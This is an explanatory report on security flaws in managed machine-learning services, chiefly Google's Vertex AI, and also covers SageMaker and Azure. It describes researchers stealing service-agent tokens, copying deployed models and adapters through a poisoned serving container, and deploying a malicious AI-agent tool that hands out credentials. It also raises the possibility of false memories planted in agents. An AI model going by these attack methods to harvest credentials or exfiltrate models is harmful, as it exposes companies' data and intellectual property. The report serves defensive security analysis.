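# Privilege escalation and model theft flaws in managed machine-learning platforms

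## How a managed training service runs a customer's code

A managed training service is a cloud product that runs a customer's training or serving code on machines the provider creates and operates. Examples include Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. A company can train a model on its own records by sending a script and the location of the data, and it pays for the hours of computing instead of buying and repairing machines. These services are widely used. Orca Security, a cloud-security company, reported from its own data that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning.

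To train a model, a managed service must read the customer's data and save the result, so it runs the customer's code under an identity that has rights over that data. Since 2021, security researchers have found ways for users with few rights, complete outsiders and poisoned models to gain unintended access to data and trained models through this arrangement. Most of the findings come from firms that sell cloud-security products and tested in their own accounts. Their reports show that an attack was possible under stated conditions, but seldom give evidence about whether an attacker ever used it.

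Google's Vertex AI is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) presented the platform on 22 April as the evolution of Vertex AI, and wrote that all Vertex AI services would from then on be available only through it. A search for the old name now returns "Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI)", as Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) noted. Security researchers still write "Vertex AI", which is the clearer name for the service that trains and serves models.

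### From a script to a served model

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants to fine-tune an open language model on claims letters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The engineer has a training script on a laptop. The letters sit in the company's customer project, the cloud project, account or subscription that belongs to the customer and holds its data and models. (Google's word is project, Amazon's is account and Microsoft's is subscription.)

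The customer first uploads the training script to the cloud. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's *Create a serverless training job* recommends a single command that packs the local code into a container image (a bundle of a program and the libraries it needs), pushes the image to Artifact Registry, Google's store for such images, and starts a custom job. A custom job is a training run that executes the user's own code or container. Amazon's SDK, the software library that customers install to use the service, uploads the script to S3, Amazon's file storage, in the customer's own account. On Azure, the engineer works inside a workspace. Creating a workspace also creates a storage account and a vault for passwords and keys, as Orca Security describes, and the storage account holds small "invoker scripts" that fetch a job's parameters, then load and run the user's code. Until a machine reads the uploaded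 files, their security depends on the storage that holds them.

Next the service creates the machines. Google does this in a tenant project, which Google Cloud's glossary defines as a project that hosts resources for a single consumer of the service. According to Google Cloud's *Managing Tenancy Units*, tenant projects belong to the organisation of the service's producer, which for Vertex AI is Google. One customer project can have several tenant projects. *ModeLeak*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, traces a tuning run through three of them. The tuning took place in one, its custom jobs ran in another, and the finished model answered requests from a third.

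Azure gives the customer more direct access to the machine. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the penetration testing firm NetSPI, describes the computers behind Azure's notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) as virtual machines that Microsoft technically manages. The customer cannot administer them like ordinary virtual machines, but has considerable control over their configuration and can open a terminal on them. NetSPI calls the service very similar to SageMaker, and Amazon likewise manages SageMaker's training machines, which it runs in its own accounts.

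The script runs under the job's own identity, not the engineer's. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the permissions of that identity determine what a Vertex AI job can read. (IAM, identity and access management, is the system that records who may do what.) The identities are separate for a practical reason: a training run can last for days and an endpoint for months, long after the person who started it has logged off or left the company.

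The three providers differ in whose identity a training job runs under. By default, a Vertex AI custom job runs as a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so that a service can act on a customer's resources. This agent is called the Custom Code Service Agent, and Google creates it when a customer first runs custom training code. A SageMaker job runs under an execution role, an AWS identity that belongs to the customer's account and that the engineer specifies when starting the job. Azure uses a managed identity, which an administrator attaches to a machine or service so that its code can call other Azure services.

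To run a SageMaker job under a role, an engineer needs a separate permission to pass that role to the service. Similarly, Google Cloud users need a permission called `actAs` to run a standing training cluster under a custom account. Using the default service agent requires no such permission, so anyone allowed to create a job can run it as the service agent. According to Google Cloud, a service agent's permissions can include reading every storage bucket in the project and all the project's data in BigQuery, Google's analytics database.

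A Vertex AI customer can replace the default identity with a custom service account, which the customer creates. Google Cloud recommends this to customers who want to give jobs fewer permissions or give different jobs access to different data. Even with a custom account, however, when a customer runs predictions in bulk, Google's service agent still reads from BigQuery and Cloud Storage, and Google's default account still fetches the container images.

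The script now reads the letters, adjusts the weights and, on all three platforms, saves the result to storage in the customer's project. Vertex AI also keeps a Model Registry in the project, a catalogue whose entries refer to the stored files. The files may contain a whole model or only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces to change how a base model behaves. An adapter is small enough to copy quickly, and it contains what the company paid to teach the model.

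The engineer deploys the model to an endpoint, an address that takes in questions and returns the model's answers. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes what happens to a model that a user uploads to Vertex AI. The SDK first copies the model's files to a staging bucket, cloud storage that holds a model or script until the service reads it. The registry then records where the files are. At deployment, a service agent reads the files and loads them into a serving container in a tenant project. The weights are then stored in two places, the customer's storage and a project that the customer does not own.

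By default, the serving container runs under yet another account, which belongs to Google and is separate from the service agents. Google Cloud guarantees only that this account can read the model's files, and advises customers not to rely on it for anything else. Customers cannot change the account's permissions. To control what the container can access, they must attach a different account when deploying the model.

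| | Vertex AI | SageMaker | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts and data before the run | Customer's buckets and image registry | Customer's S3 storage | Customer's storage account, which comes with the workspace |
| Training machines | Google's, in a tenant project | Amazon's, in Amazon's own accounts | Microsoft manages them; the customer sets much of the configuration |
| Identity of the training code | Google's service agent, with rights in the customer project; the customer can substitute its own account | Execution role in the customer's account | Managed identity in the customer's subscription; in notebooks often the user's own identity as well |
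| Finished weights | Customer project | Customer's S3 storage | Customer's storage account |
| Serving machines | Google's, in a different tenant project | Amazon's | Microsoft's |
| Identity of the serving code | An account that Google manages; the customer can substitute its own | Execution role in the customer's account | Managed identity |
| Output logs of the job | Customer project | Customer's account | Customer's storage account |

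The storage and machine rows are similar across the platforms, but the identities differ in who owns them. An execution role belongs to the customer, who can read its permissions, reduce them or delete the role, so the customer can fix an overly powerful role in their own account. A service agent belongs to Google, even though its rights apply to the customer's data. The account behind a default Vertex AI endpoint is even further removed from the customer, because Google owns both the account and the project it works in.

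A customer can read what its script printed, but its logs will probably not show what an intruder does on the provider's side of the service, such as listing other containers in a tenant project. Those actions happen in a project that the customer does not administer.

### Access tokens, metadata servers and scopes

A program proves its identity with an access token, a short-lived credential that lets whoever holds it act as that identity. The token is a long string of characters that the program attaches to each request. The storage service checks that the token is genuine and current and that the identity has the necessary permission, but it does not ordinarily check which program sent the request. A token copied to another computer therefore generally works there too until it expires, which on Google Cloud is usually an hour after it is issued.

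Code on a cloud machine gets the machine's access token from a metadata server at a local address. *Training Models in Vertex AI*, a set of workshop lessons, describes how this works in a Vertex AI notebook. When the code connects to storage without giving credentials, Google's library queries the metadata server, receives the project's name and a token for the service account, and continues. On a laptop, the same code would fail until the user logged in. Google Cloud advises customers to write training code that finds its credentials automatically this way. SageMaker and Azure have local addresses that serve the same purpose.

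Using a metadata server is safer than the older practice of saving a permanent key in a file beside the code, where it could leak with the code and stay valid for years. With a metadata server, there is no key file to leak, and a stolen token soon expires.

But the metadata server gives the token to any program on the machine that requests it. That could be the engineer's script, a library the script imports, a notebook cell that a colleague inserted, or a model file in a format that runs code when it loads. The provider can't simply block the address, because the engineer's script needs the token to read the claims letters. Anyone who gets code to run inside a job therefore has the permissions of the job's identity, and the practical risk depends on how broad those permissions are.

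On Google Cloud, an OAuth scope limits which services a token may call. A request succeeds only if the identity has the permission and the token has the scope. For example, if a service agent may read every bucket in a project but its token has only the scope for writing logs, an attempt to read a bucket fails. If the token has the scope that covers all of Google Cloud, only the agent's permissions limit what it can do. The scopes of a machine's token come from the machine's configuration. Google creates the machine in a tenant project, so it chooses the scopes.

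Azure's scopes restrict code less. NetSPI found that a managed identity's token works by default with Azure's management interface, and that to reach a vault or the company's user directory, code has to name that service when it requests a token. The same code can make several requests, so a scope limits a single token but doesn't stop the program from getting others. AWS role credentials have no OAuth scopes. The code can do whatever the role's policies permit, unless someone has added a narrower policy for that session.

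When single sign-on is active, as it is by default, code on an Azure notebook machine can obtain a user's token as well as the managed identity's. NetSPI received the token of the person running the notebook, while Orca Security describes it as the token of the machine's designated owner. These will usually be the same person, since Azure associates each such machine with an individual user. If that person administers the whole subscription, any code that gets into the notebook can do so too.

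### Four boundaries that a flaw can cross

The severity of a leaked token depends on what it gives access to and who can use it. A managed training service should enforce four boundaries: between a user and a service identity within a customer project, between deployments, between customers, and between customers and the provider.

Suppose the insurance company lets the engineer start training jobs but not read the payroll files. If the job's identity can read those files, the engineer can write a "training script" that reads them. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that nobody granted to the user or program, and it crosses the boundary between user and service identity. XM Cyber, another security vendor, reported a case on Vertex AI in which a user with permission only to view a computing cluster could gain full control of it. The attacker in such cases is an insider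 or someone who has stolen an insider's password. How much the boundary protects depends on how the company divides its work between projects. According to Google Cloud, the authorised users of a project can access, change and delete each other's registered models, so if a company keeps everything in one project, an attacker may have few further rights to gain.

An attacker can cross from one deployment to another without a disloyal employee's help if someone downloads a malicious model from a public repository in good faith and deploys it beside the company's own. Unit 42 deployed such a model in its test project and could copy the other models there. Google's tenant projects did not prevent this because each one serves a single customer and holds all of that customer's endpoints, so they only separate customers from each other.

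When people ask whether a cloud is safe, most are thinking of the boundary between customers. An attacker who crosses it starts from their own ordinary account, with no rights or accomplice in the victim's project. Hadad showed that an attacker could do this knowing only the victim's project ID, which is often public, if the victim kept the SDK's default settings and did not yet have a default staging bucket in the region concerned. A flaw of this kind can threaten many companies at once, whereas one confined to a single project exposes only the customer who has the hostile user or model.

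Finally, a customer's code can reach things that belong to the provider, such as internal software images or the configuration of the service itself. The Unit 42 researchers downloaded images from Google's restricted repositories from inside their custom job, but could not determine how far their access extended. Such images may help an attacker look for faults in software that serves other customers, though downloading them does not itself expose customer data. The same job had already moved from the user's identity to the service's, so a single weakness can breach more than one boundary. The repairs can also fall to different parties, since a customer can replace the service agent with its own account but only Google can restrict access to its repositories.

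## Google service agents with more rights than the users who trigger them

Between November 2024 and March 2026, researchers at Unit 42 and XM Cyber published four ways to obtain the access token of a Google service agent on Vertex AI. The first three can be used by a user with modest rights in the customer project, while the fourth requires the customer to deploy a hostile program. According to Unit 42, Google fixed the first flaw. Google called the next two intended behaviour and responded to the fourth mainly by revising its documentation.

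### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has more rights than its caller and the caller induces it to use them on the caller's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, took the idea from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had let it write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

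A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the records. The user had only run a program that was open to users and typed a file name. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which one a given write should use, and the operating system accepted either.

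This kind of attack requires four conditions. The program must have a right that the caller lacks, and the caller must be allowed to use the program. The caller must also supply something that determines what the program does with its rights. Finally, the access control system must check only the program's rights. All four conditions hold in the insurance company's payroll example, where the engineer writes the job's code and the storage service checks only the service agent's rights.

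The Tymshare user could misdirect one kind of write by choosing a file name. The Vertex AI engineer can do more, because they supply the whole program and can make it send out the service agent's token.

An engineer who exploits a service agent's extra rights logs in under their own name and starts a job they are allowed to start. A second login factor or a password reset, which a company can use against someone with a stolen password, does nothing to stop them.

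A confused deputy also differs from a user who has too many rights. If an administrator had given the engineer a role that includes the payroll files, anyone reviewing the engineer's roles could see the mistake and correct it. With a confused deputy, a reviewer would see only the right to start jobs, because the right to read payroll belongs to the service agent. The distinction becomes less clear once a provider documents that permission to start a job carries the agent's rights with it, because the provider can then argue that the administrator granted those rights too.

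Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Hardy found that some programs needed more than two, and that the changes spread through the system. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. A user who was not allowed to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

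A more common defence is to check the caller's permissions as well as the program's. Google Cloud's `actAs` permission is one such check, but it doesn't cover the default service agent, so permission to create a job was enough to escalate privileges in Unit 42's first case.

### One permission to create a custom job

The first ModeLeak flaw starts with a single permission, the right to create a custom job. The second, in which a poisoned model copies other models alongside it, doesn't require the attacker to have this permission. Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty, the researchers named by The Hacker News, could place their own code in the job's container settings or in the container image. They built an image that connected back to them when the job started and gave them a command line inside the job. Up to this point, they had used the product as Google designed it.

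The job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. The researchers obtained that agent's credentials from the metadata server and extracted the script that had set up the machine. Unit 42 reported that the agent could create, read, write and delete all the storage buckets in the customer project and access all its BigQuery tables. It could also list every service account there. The researchers used the agent's identity to list, read and export data that their original account should never have reached. SC Media reported that the agent's permissions gave far more access than a user needs to launch the job.

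An attacker could steal the insurance company's models as well as its payroll files. The same storage holds trained model weights, so an engineer who isn't allowed to open a colleague's model could copy it from the bucket. Write access is arguably worse than read access, because an attacker could alter training data or replace a model file while the service kept running normally. Unit 42 listed the write permission but described only reading and exporting.

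The researchers also found information about Google's restricted image repositories in the set-up script. They could use the agent's credentials to open images that their original account could not access.

Unit 42 wrote that Google had since fixed "these specific issues". SC Media and The Hacker News repeated that Google had dealt with both flaws, but none of the three described what Google changed or when. One of Unit 42's screenshots shows a model evaluation created in December 2023, so the research may have begun, and the behaviour it describes may have existed, most of a year before publication in November 2024.

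### A read-only user with full control of a machine

In January 2026, *Double Agent*, XM Cyber's account of its research (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), described an attack that involved the same service agent and required even less access. The attack started from the predefined Vertex AI Viewer role, which an administrator might give to an auditor or a manager who should be able to look at the company's machine-learning work but not change it.

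Their first finding concerns Ray, a software library that spreads a Python program over many machines. Customers can run a cluster of such machines through Ray on Vertex AI, which automatically attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the cluster's head node. To reach the head node, a user needed only permission to list persistent clusters and to view their details, and the Viewer role includes both permissions. Google's web console showed users with that role a link to an interactive shell on the head node, where they could type commands as root, the account with full control of a machine.

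From there the viewer could obtain the service agent's token from the metadata server and use it to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data. The only other requirement was an existing Ray cluster in the project. The `actAs` check would not have prevented this, because Google Cloud applies it to the person who creates the cluster, who would normally be someone other than the viewer.

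Shparaga and Hasson describe both their findings as confused deputy attacks. The label fits the Ray case only loosely, because the viewer takes over the machine a program runs on rather than misdirecting the program. The most obvious fault is that a read-only role lets a user open a root shell.

Their second finding fits the label better. Vertex AI's Agent Engine hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses among functions, called tools, to carry out a request. (A service agent is only an identity, but each AI agent on Agent Engine runs under a service agent by default.) Developers can write AI agents with ADK, Google's toolkit for building them. To deploy one, ADK packs the Python code into a pickle file, a format that can run code when loaded, and uploads it to a staging bucket. Agent Engine then runs the code on a machine that Google manages.

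The attacker in this case has permission to update an existing deployment. Shparaga and Hasson hid code in an ordinary currency-conversion tool and updated the deployment. When a query triggered the tool, the code ran and gave them access to the machine, where they could collect the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's token. An employee who knew nothing about the attack could also have triggered the code by asking for an exchange rate.

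The new code for such an update has to pass through a staging bucket, but the researchers found that a public bucket belonging to any account could be used. An attacker with no storage rights in the victim's project could therefore gain an identity that could read the buckets there.

The Reasoning Engine Service Agent has different rights from the Custom Code Service Agent. It can read stored chat sessions, the memories that AI agents keep from earlier conversations, and the contents of storage buckets. If a company's customers discuss insurance claims with an AI agent, an attacker could read those conversations as well as the company's stored files. Shparaga and Hasson drew attention only to the read access, but the permissions they list also cover creating, changing and deleting memories. An attacker with those permissions could presumably plant false memories that affect the AI agent's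 later answers.

Google has a reasonable defence for part of this, because an administrator who lets someone update a program's code should expect that person to be able to run code. The administrator is less likely to expect that the code will be able to read every conversation and bucket in the project. The defence is weaker in the Ray case, because the word "viewer" does not suggest control of a machine.

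### "Working as intended"

When XM Cyber disclosed the two findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, described the same findings as a "high-severity" vulnerability in *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026). Its notice relays XM Cyber's disclosure and adds no independent test.

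Google's documentation supports part of the reply. A May 2025 copy of Google Cloud's Chinese guide to access control, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, lists the Custom Code Service Agent as the identity for both custom training code and Ray application code. Google had therefore published the link between Ray and this agent at least eight months before XM Cyber reported it. The listing explains why the agent's token was on the head node, but not why a read-only user should be able to open a root shell there.

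The guide's general description also left out some of what these identities could do. The Japanese version, Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, in a copy from July 2025, describes the service agents' permissions as including read-only access to all Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in the project. XM Cyber's researchers found in January 2026 that the Custom Code Service Agent could also write to both. An administrator would have had to look up that agent's role and read through its permissions to discover this.

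There is little sign that Google has changed the behaviour since. In August 2026 the XM Cyber post still had no update about a fix. According to Google Cloud's list of roles as of July 2026, the Custom Code Service Agent can still create and delete buckets, read and write the files in them, and read and update BigQuery tables. Google may have changed the console link or the Viewer role without announcing it, which only a test in a live project would show. Until a company has run that test, it is safer to assume that anyone with the Viewer role can reach the data of a project that runs a Ray cluster.

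Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to review who has the Viewer role and to give the two cluster permissions only to people who need access to the machines. They also recommend restricting who can update Agent Engine deployments and using Google's threat detection to monitor the service. These measures reduce the number of people who can obtain a token but do not reduce the token's permissions.

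### Google's private images and the "Double Agents" findings

Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described another way to gain access to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. The researchers built an AI agent with ADK and gave it a tool that fetched credentials from the metadata server. Any call to the AI agent then returned the service agent's token. In their scenarios, a company deploys an AI agent built by someone else, believing it to be useful, or an attacker takes over the company's own AI agent.

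The token gave Unit 42's researchers unrestricted read access to every storage bucket in the customer project. Unit 42 does not state the minimum rights needed to deploy such a program, so its test is weaker evidence than XM Cyber's of what a low-privileged employee could do. Both firms list the same four storage permissions, which let the agent list buckets and files, view a bucket's details and read a file's contents, but not write data.

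The same token also gave access to some of Google's own repositories. The deployment logs contained the name of a private one that an ordinary user account could not open. With the service agent's credentials, the researchers downloaded the images at the core of the reasoning engine from it. They could also list other restricted images they had not known existed. In the tenant project, they found deployment files, one of which contained the name of a restricted Google bucket, but Google's controls blocked their attempt to open it.

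Altering these images would have been more serious than reading them, because Google uses its base images to build other customers' deployments and a change could have affected every customer. When Unit 42 raised this possibility with Google's security team, Google replied that strong controls prevent the service agent from changing production images and that nobody can override these controls.

Unit 42 accepted this answer and concluded that the design blocks such an attack. It reports no attempt to write to the repositories, so its conclusion depends on Google's assurance. That assurance is plausible because Google Cloud has separate permissions for downloading from a repository and uploading to it, and an identity that runs finished images does not need to upload.

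After this disclosure, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. It also changed how ADK deploys programs, so Unit 42's original code might no longer work. Unit 42 does not say whether the new workflow stops a malicious tool from getting the token or only requires different code, and it does not mention any reduction in the default agent's permissions.

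### Working out what an attacker gains

The four findings differ in how the attacker gets a token, but the same calculation gives the resulting damage. Let *P* be everything the service agent's permissions allow, *S* everything the token's OAuth scopes allow, and *C* everything the caller could do already. The rights gained, *G*, are then

*G* = (*P* ∩ *S*) − *C*

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and it is used here because a request needs both the permission and the scope. Subtracting *C* removes whatever the caller was already entitled to do.

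Suppose an auditor at the insurance company has the Vertex AI Viewer role and separate permission to read a bucket of published reports, and that a Ray cluster is running in the project. The first four rows of the table apply the calculation to the token XM Cyber obtained from the head node. The last row uses the Agent Engine token from "Double Agents".

| Action | Agent has the permission | Token has the scope | Auditor could already do it | Right gained |
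|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the published reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the claims letters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwrite the fine-tuned weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Get a token for the payroll system's account | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read an employee's mailbox (Agent Engine token) | No | Yes | No | No |

The fourth row shows the most important limit on XM Cyber's attack. The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to obtain access tokens for other service accounts and to sign data in their name. An attacker who could use either permission could go from reading a project's data to acting as its most powerful service account. Shparaga and Hasson tested the token and found that its limited scope blocked all identity operations, so these permissions were in *P* but not in *P* ∩ *S*.

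This limit is real, but only Google controls it. If Google widened the scope on a Ray head node, perhaps to make a new feature work, a viewer could take over other accounts even if the customer hadn't changed any settings.

The same rule also inconveniences ordinary users. In a Google Cloud forum thread, *Problems with calling Gemini API from Vertex training job*, a customer reported that Google refused a training job's call to the Gemini language model for "insufficient authentication scopes". The customer had given the job's account three Vertex AI roles. Adding a fourth would probably not have helped, because the refusal concerned *S* and a role enlarges only *P*.

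In the mailbox example, the service agent's permissions limited what the token could do. Unit 42 found that the Agent Engine token had scopes for Google Workspace, the company's suite of office services, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive. But an action must be allowed by both the token's scopes and the service agent's permissions, and by default the agent has no permission to access anybody's mail or documents, so the token could not open any mailbox.

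Unit 42 still objected to the broad scopes, which customers could not edit, because they left the agent's access to individual files as the only barrier where there should be two. If someone later gave the service agent access to a Drive folder, anyone holding the token could read it immediately. Companies do share documents with Google's service agents. For instance, Google Cloud says that to use a BigQuery table that draws on a Google Sheet, a customer has to share the sheet with the main Vertex AI service agent, although Unit 42 tested a different agent.

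The calculation covers only immediate rights. Overwriting a file can lead to further rights if another identity later loads the file and runs the code in it. For a sole developer who owns the whole customer project, *C* already contains nearly everything the agent can do there, so the gain within that project is close to zero.

### What the 2024 fix can have changed

The same calculation is harder to do for ModeLeak's custom-job flaw, because Unit 42 published the agent's permissions but not the token's scopes. Without the scopes, it is also harder to tell what Google fixed. Unit 42 reported in November 2024 that Google had eliminated the problem. In January 2026, XM Cyber obtained a token for the same agent and used it on the same kinds of data.

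Google evidently did not permanently remove the agent's access to customer data. The July 2026 list of roles still contains the storage and BigQuery permissions that made the 2024 finding serious, as well as permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which was also in Unit 42's original list. Google also still runs custom jobs as this agent by default. Removing the permissions or changing the default would have broken training scripts at companies that rely on the default identity to access their data, which may be why Google did neither.

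Google may have fixed this by narrowing the token's scopes. If a custom job's token in 2023 could perform identity operations, removing that scope would have stopped an attacker from moving on to other accounts without affecting ordinary training. XM Cyber's blocked token is consistent with such a change, but it came from a Ray head node, not a custom job. Neither firm published a custom job's scopes from before and after the fix. The forum customer's refused request shows that training jobs can have limited scopes, but the request is undated, so it doesn't show when the limit appeared.

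Google may also have closed the path to its internal image repositories. Such a narrow repair would fit Unit 42's wording about specific issues and protect Google's own property, and it need not have affected any customer's job. In 2026 a different service agent could still download private images from other Google repositories, so the 2024 fix, whatever it was, did not remove this kind of access for all of Google's service agents.

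Most likely, Google restricted access to its own repositories, and perhaps narrowed the token as well, but left the custom job's access to the customer's data in place. This is an inference, since neither Google nor Unit 42 has published the details. If it is right, unauthorised access to all the data services in a project, the harm Unit 42 put first in its summary, remained possible after the fix.

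Google's current documentation for the agent's role describes permission to create custom jobs as "highly privileged" and says it "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. Unit 42 reported something close to this as a vulnerability, but Google now presents it as a property of the permission. It is unclear when Google added the warning, and therefore whether it was part of the 2024 repair.

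The warning gives administrators reason to treat permission to start a training job as permission to read and change the project's data. It is less useful to someone who only checks what each employee's role allows, because the storage rights are still listed under the service agent. It also covers only people who create custom jobs, so it would not alert anyone that the auditor with the Viewer role can reach the same agent through a Ray cluster.

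## Theft of deployed models and adapters from Google's side of Vertex AI

The second ModeLeak flaw exposed the copies of deployed models that Vertex AI keeps in Google's tenant project. An attacker could reach them once someone at the victim company had deployed a poisoned model.

### From one poisoned model to all the others

Unit 42's researchers trained a harmless model on Vertex AI and exported it to a bucket. The export contained the model's files and a settings file naming the container image that would serve it. They substituted their own image, which would give them a command line when it started, then imported the altered model into the Model Registry and deployed it to an endpoint. Because the malicious code was in the serving software, a scan of the weights alone would have missed it.

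The container ran in a tenant project under the default account for endpoints, `custom-online-prediction`. The researchers were unable to read the list of the account's permissions, but they could test permissions individually and found that the account had only read access. They used it to list the tenant project's resources, which included three Kubernetes clusters. (Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster.)

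The account could also obtain credentials for the clusters, because Google links its cloud accounts to identities inside Kubernetes. The researchers could list containers, but their attempts to create, change, delete and enter them all failed. They saw two containers in the cluster that served their endpoint, built from their own malicious images, which they had deployed separately. Vertex AI had given each deployment its own image repository, yet the researchers could run code in one deployment to find where the other's image was.

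They then used the account's token to download the images to a remote machine. They found the image of a different endpoint in another cluster, and two more in a third. These came from other teams' deployments in the same customer project. The researchers found that they could download the images of all the project's deployed models.

A stolen image doesn't always contain a model because, according to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*, a customer can put the weights inside the image or have the container load them from storage when it starts. Unit 42 found the stored weights in the tenant project's buckets, which held a copy of every deployed model. The account could list these buckets and copy their contents. Numbers in the folder names matched deployment IDs, so the researchers could trace the copies to models in their own registry.

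Some buckets also held adapters for tuned language models. Google's console disables the export button for these models, so an intruder could take a file that the customer who paid for the tuning could not download from the console.

### Why read access was enough

An attacker needs only read access to a model's files to steal it. Google's controls prevented attackers from tampering with other teams' models, which would have required write access, but did not keep the weights confidential.

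The account needs some read access because Vertex AI copies a model's files to a Google-managed bucket when a customer registers the model, and the serving container downloads them from there. If Google removed this access, endpoints that load their weights from storage would stop working.

The account's permission was too broad. A container that serves the insurance company's claims model needs only that model's files, but the account could read every bucket in the tenant project. Google had separated the deployments into different buckets, repositories and clusters but had given one identity read access to all of them, so any code running as that identity could read every deployed model. Unit 42 warned that permission to deploy a model may seem harmless but could give access to all the other models in a vulnerable project.

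How much an attacker gained depended on the access they already had. An outsider who planted the poisoned model had no prior rights in the project, so every model they obtained was a gain. An employee with rights to the Model Registry could probably already open many of the ordinary models, but even that employee would not have had access to the adapters before the attack.

### Whose models the attack exposed

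The attack was "cross-project" only in the sense that it passed through a project belonging to Google. The poisoned model started in the customer project, then ran in Google's tenant project and copied other models there. Unit 42 took models only from its own test project, so it did not show that an attacker could take another customer's models.

This fits the purpose of tenant projects, which separate customers from each other but don't separate one customer's deployments from each other. Google groups tenant projects into tenancy units and allows each consumer of a managed service one active unit. A unit's name includes the customer project's number, so two projects owned by the same company should have separate units.

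Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a different fault that did send data to the wrong recipients. In September 2025, the Vertex AI API misrouted a limited number of streamed responses from certain third-party models, which exposed the models' answers but not their weights.

### How quickly an adapter can be copied

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used method of producing adapters. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, write the result for one layer as

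*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

Here *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix of the base model, which tuning leaves unchanged. The adapter consists of a *d* × *r* matrix *A* and an *r* × *k* matrix *B*. Their product has the same shape as *W*, but together they contain far fewer weights than *W* because the rank *r* is small.

Suppose a company tunes a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers, and applies an adapter of rank 16 to two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in each layer. Each of those matrices then needs

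16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 adapter weights

There are 160 such matrices, so the adapter has about 42 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 84 MB, compared with 140 GB for the full model.

| Connection speed | Time to copy the adapter | Time to copy the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | About 7 seconds | About 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 11 minutes | About 13 days |

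A provider could make the theft of a large model slow and conspicuous by limiting outgoing traffic, but the limit would hardly delay the theft of an adapter. An 84 MB transfer could easily pass unnoticed among an endpoint's ordinary traffic, and even at rank 64 the adapter would take up only about 336 MB. Unit 42 did not publish the size of the adapters it copied or say how Google had produced them, so these figures only indicate the likely scale.

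### What a stolen adapter is worth

Unit 42 warned that attackers with access to the adapters "could replicate your custom tuning and optimizations". To do so, they would also need the base model, because the adapter supplies *A* and *B* but not the base model's weights, *W*. Ran and colleagues write that LoRA models "must be used with their pre-trained model".

If the base model is public, a thief who has the adapter file can download the base model and run an exact copy of the customer's model. Even an imperfect copy of the adapter can work nearly as well. *VeilTune* (2026) tested protocols that let one party tune a private adapter on another party's data, and showed that the data's owner could reconstruct the adapter from values revealed during training. The reconstructed adapters, for the public language model RoBERTa-large, came close to the originals in accuracy, and under one protocol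 they reached 99.2% and 99.5% agreement with them on two tasks.

If the base model is closed, as Google's own Gemini models are, the thief has corrections to weights they don't have access to. Adding the adapter to another model would generally fail because the matrices have different shapes. Even where the shapes match, the corrections were calculated for different weights.

Stealing many adapters for the same closed model would not help either. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) sets out to recover a base model from several LoRA-tuned versions of it, but its attacker starts with the merged weights, *W*′, in which the base model's weights are still present. Separate adapter files contain only *A* and *B*.

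An adapter for a closed model could still become useful if the base model's weights leaked later, or if the thief found a service that would load the adapter onto the right model. Someone who could read the file's format might also learn how many layers the provider tunes and how wide they are, because the dimensions of *A* and *B* follow those of the matrices they modify.

Unit 42 reported copying the adapters, but not running one. Its warning holds for adapters of public models and for the complete machine-learning models it also copied, which need no separate base. It copied adapters of closed models too, but no one has demonstrated replicating a model from them.

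### What an adapter reveals about its training data

Unit 42 also warned that stolen adapters could expose sensitive information from fine-tuning, though it did not report extracting any. Research findings on this risk differ depending on whether the attacker also has the base model.

An adapter alone can reveal some information about its training. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a program to infer from an adapter's weights what it had learned, without running the base model or seeing the training data. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the program scored about 90% at identifying facial attributes in the training data of image-model adapters, and 74% for the traits of bird species. It scored only 61% for language-model adapters trained on text expressing different emotions.

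It was much better at estimating how well an adapter worked. Its predicted scores for language-model adapters on a set of science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the real scores. A thief with a hundred adapters might therefore find it easier to pick out the best ones than to work out which texts they were trained on.

Even this would be difficult with a closed model. Han and colleagues trained their program on collections of adapters for the same base model, each labelled with its data or its score, and a thief would need a similar collection for the closed model. A program that recognises the emotional tone of the insurance company's letters would also reveal far less than a claimant's name.

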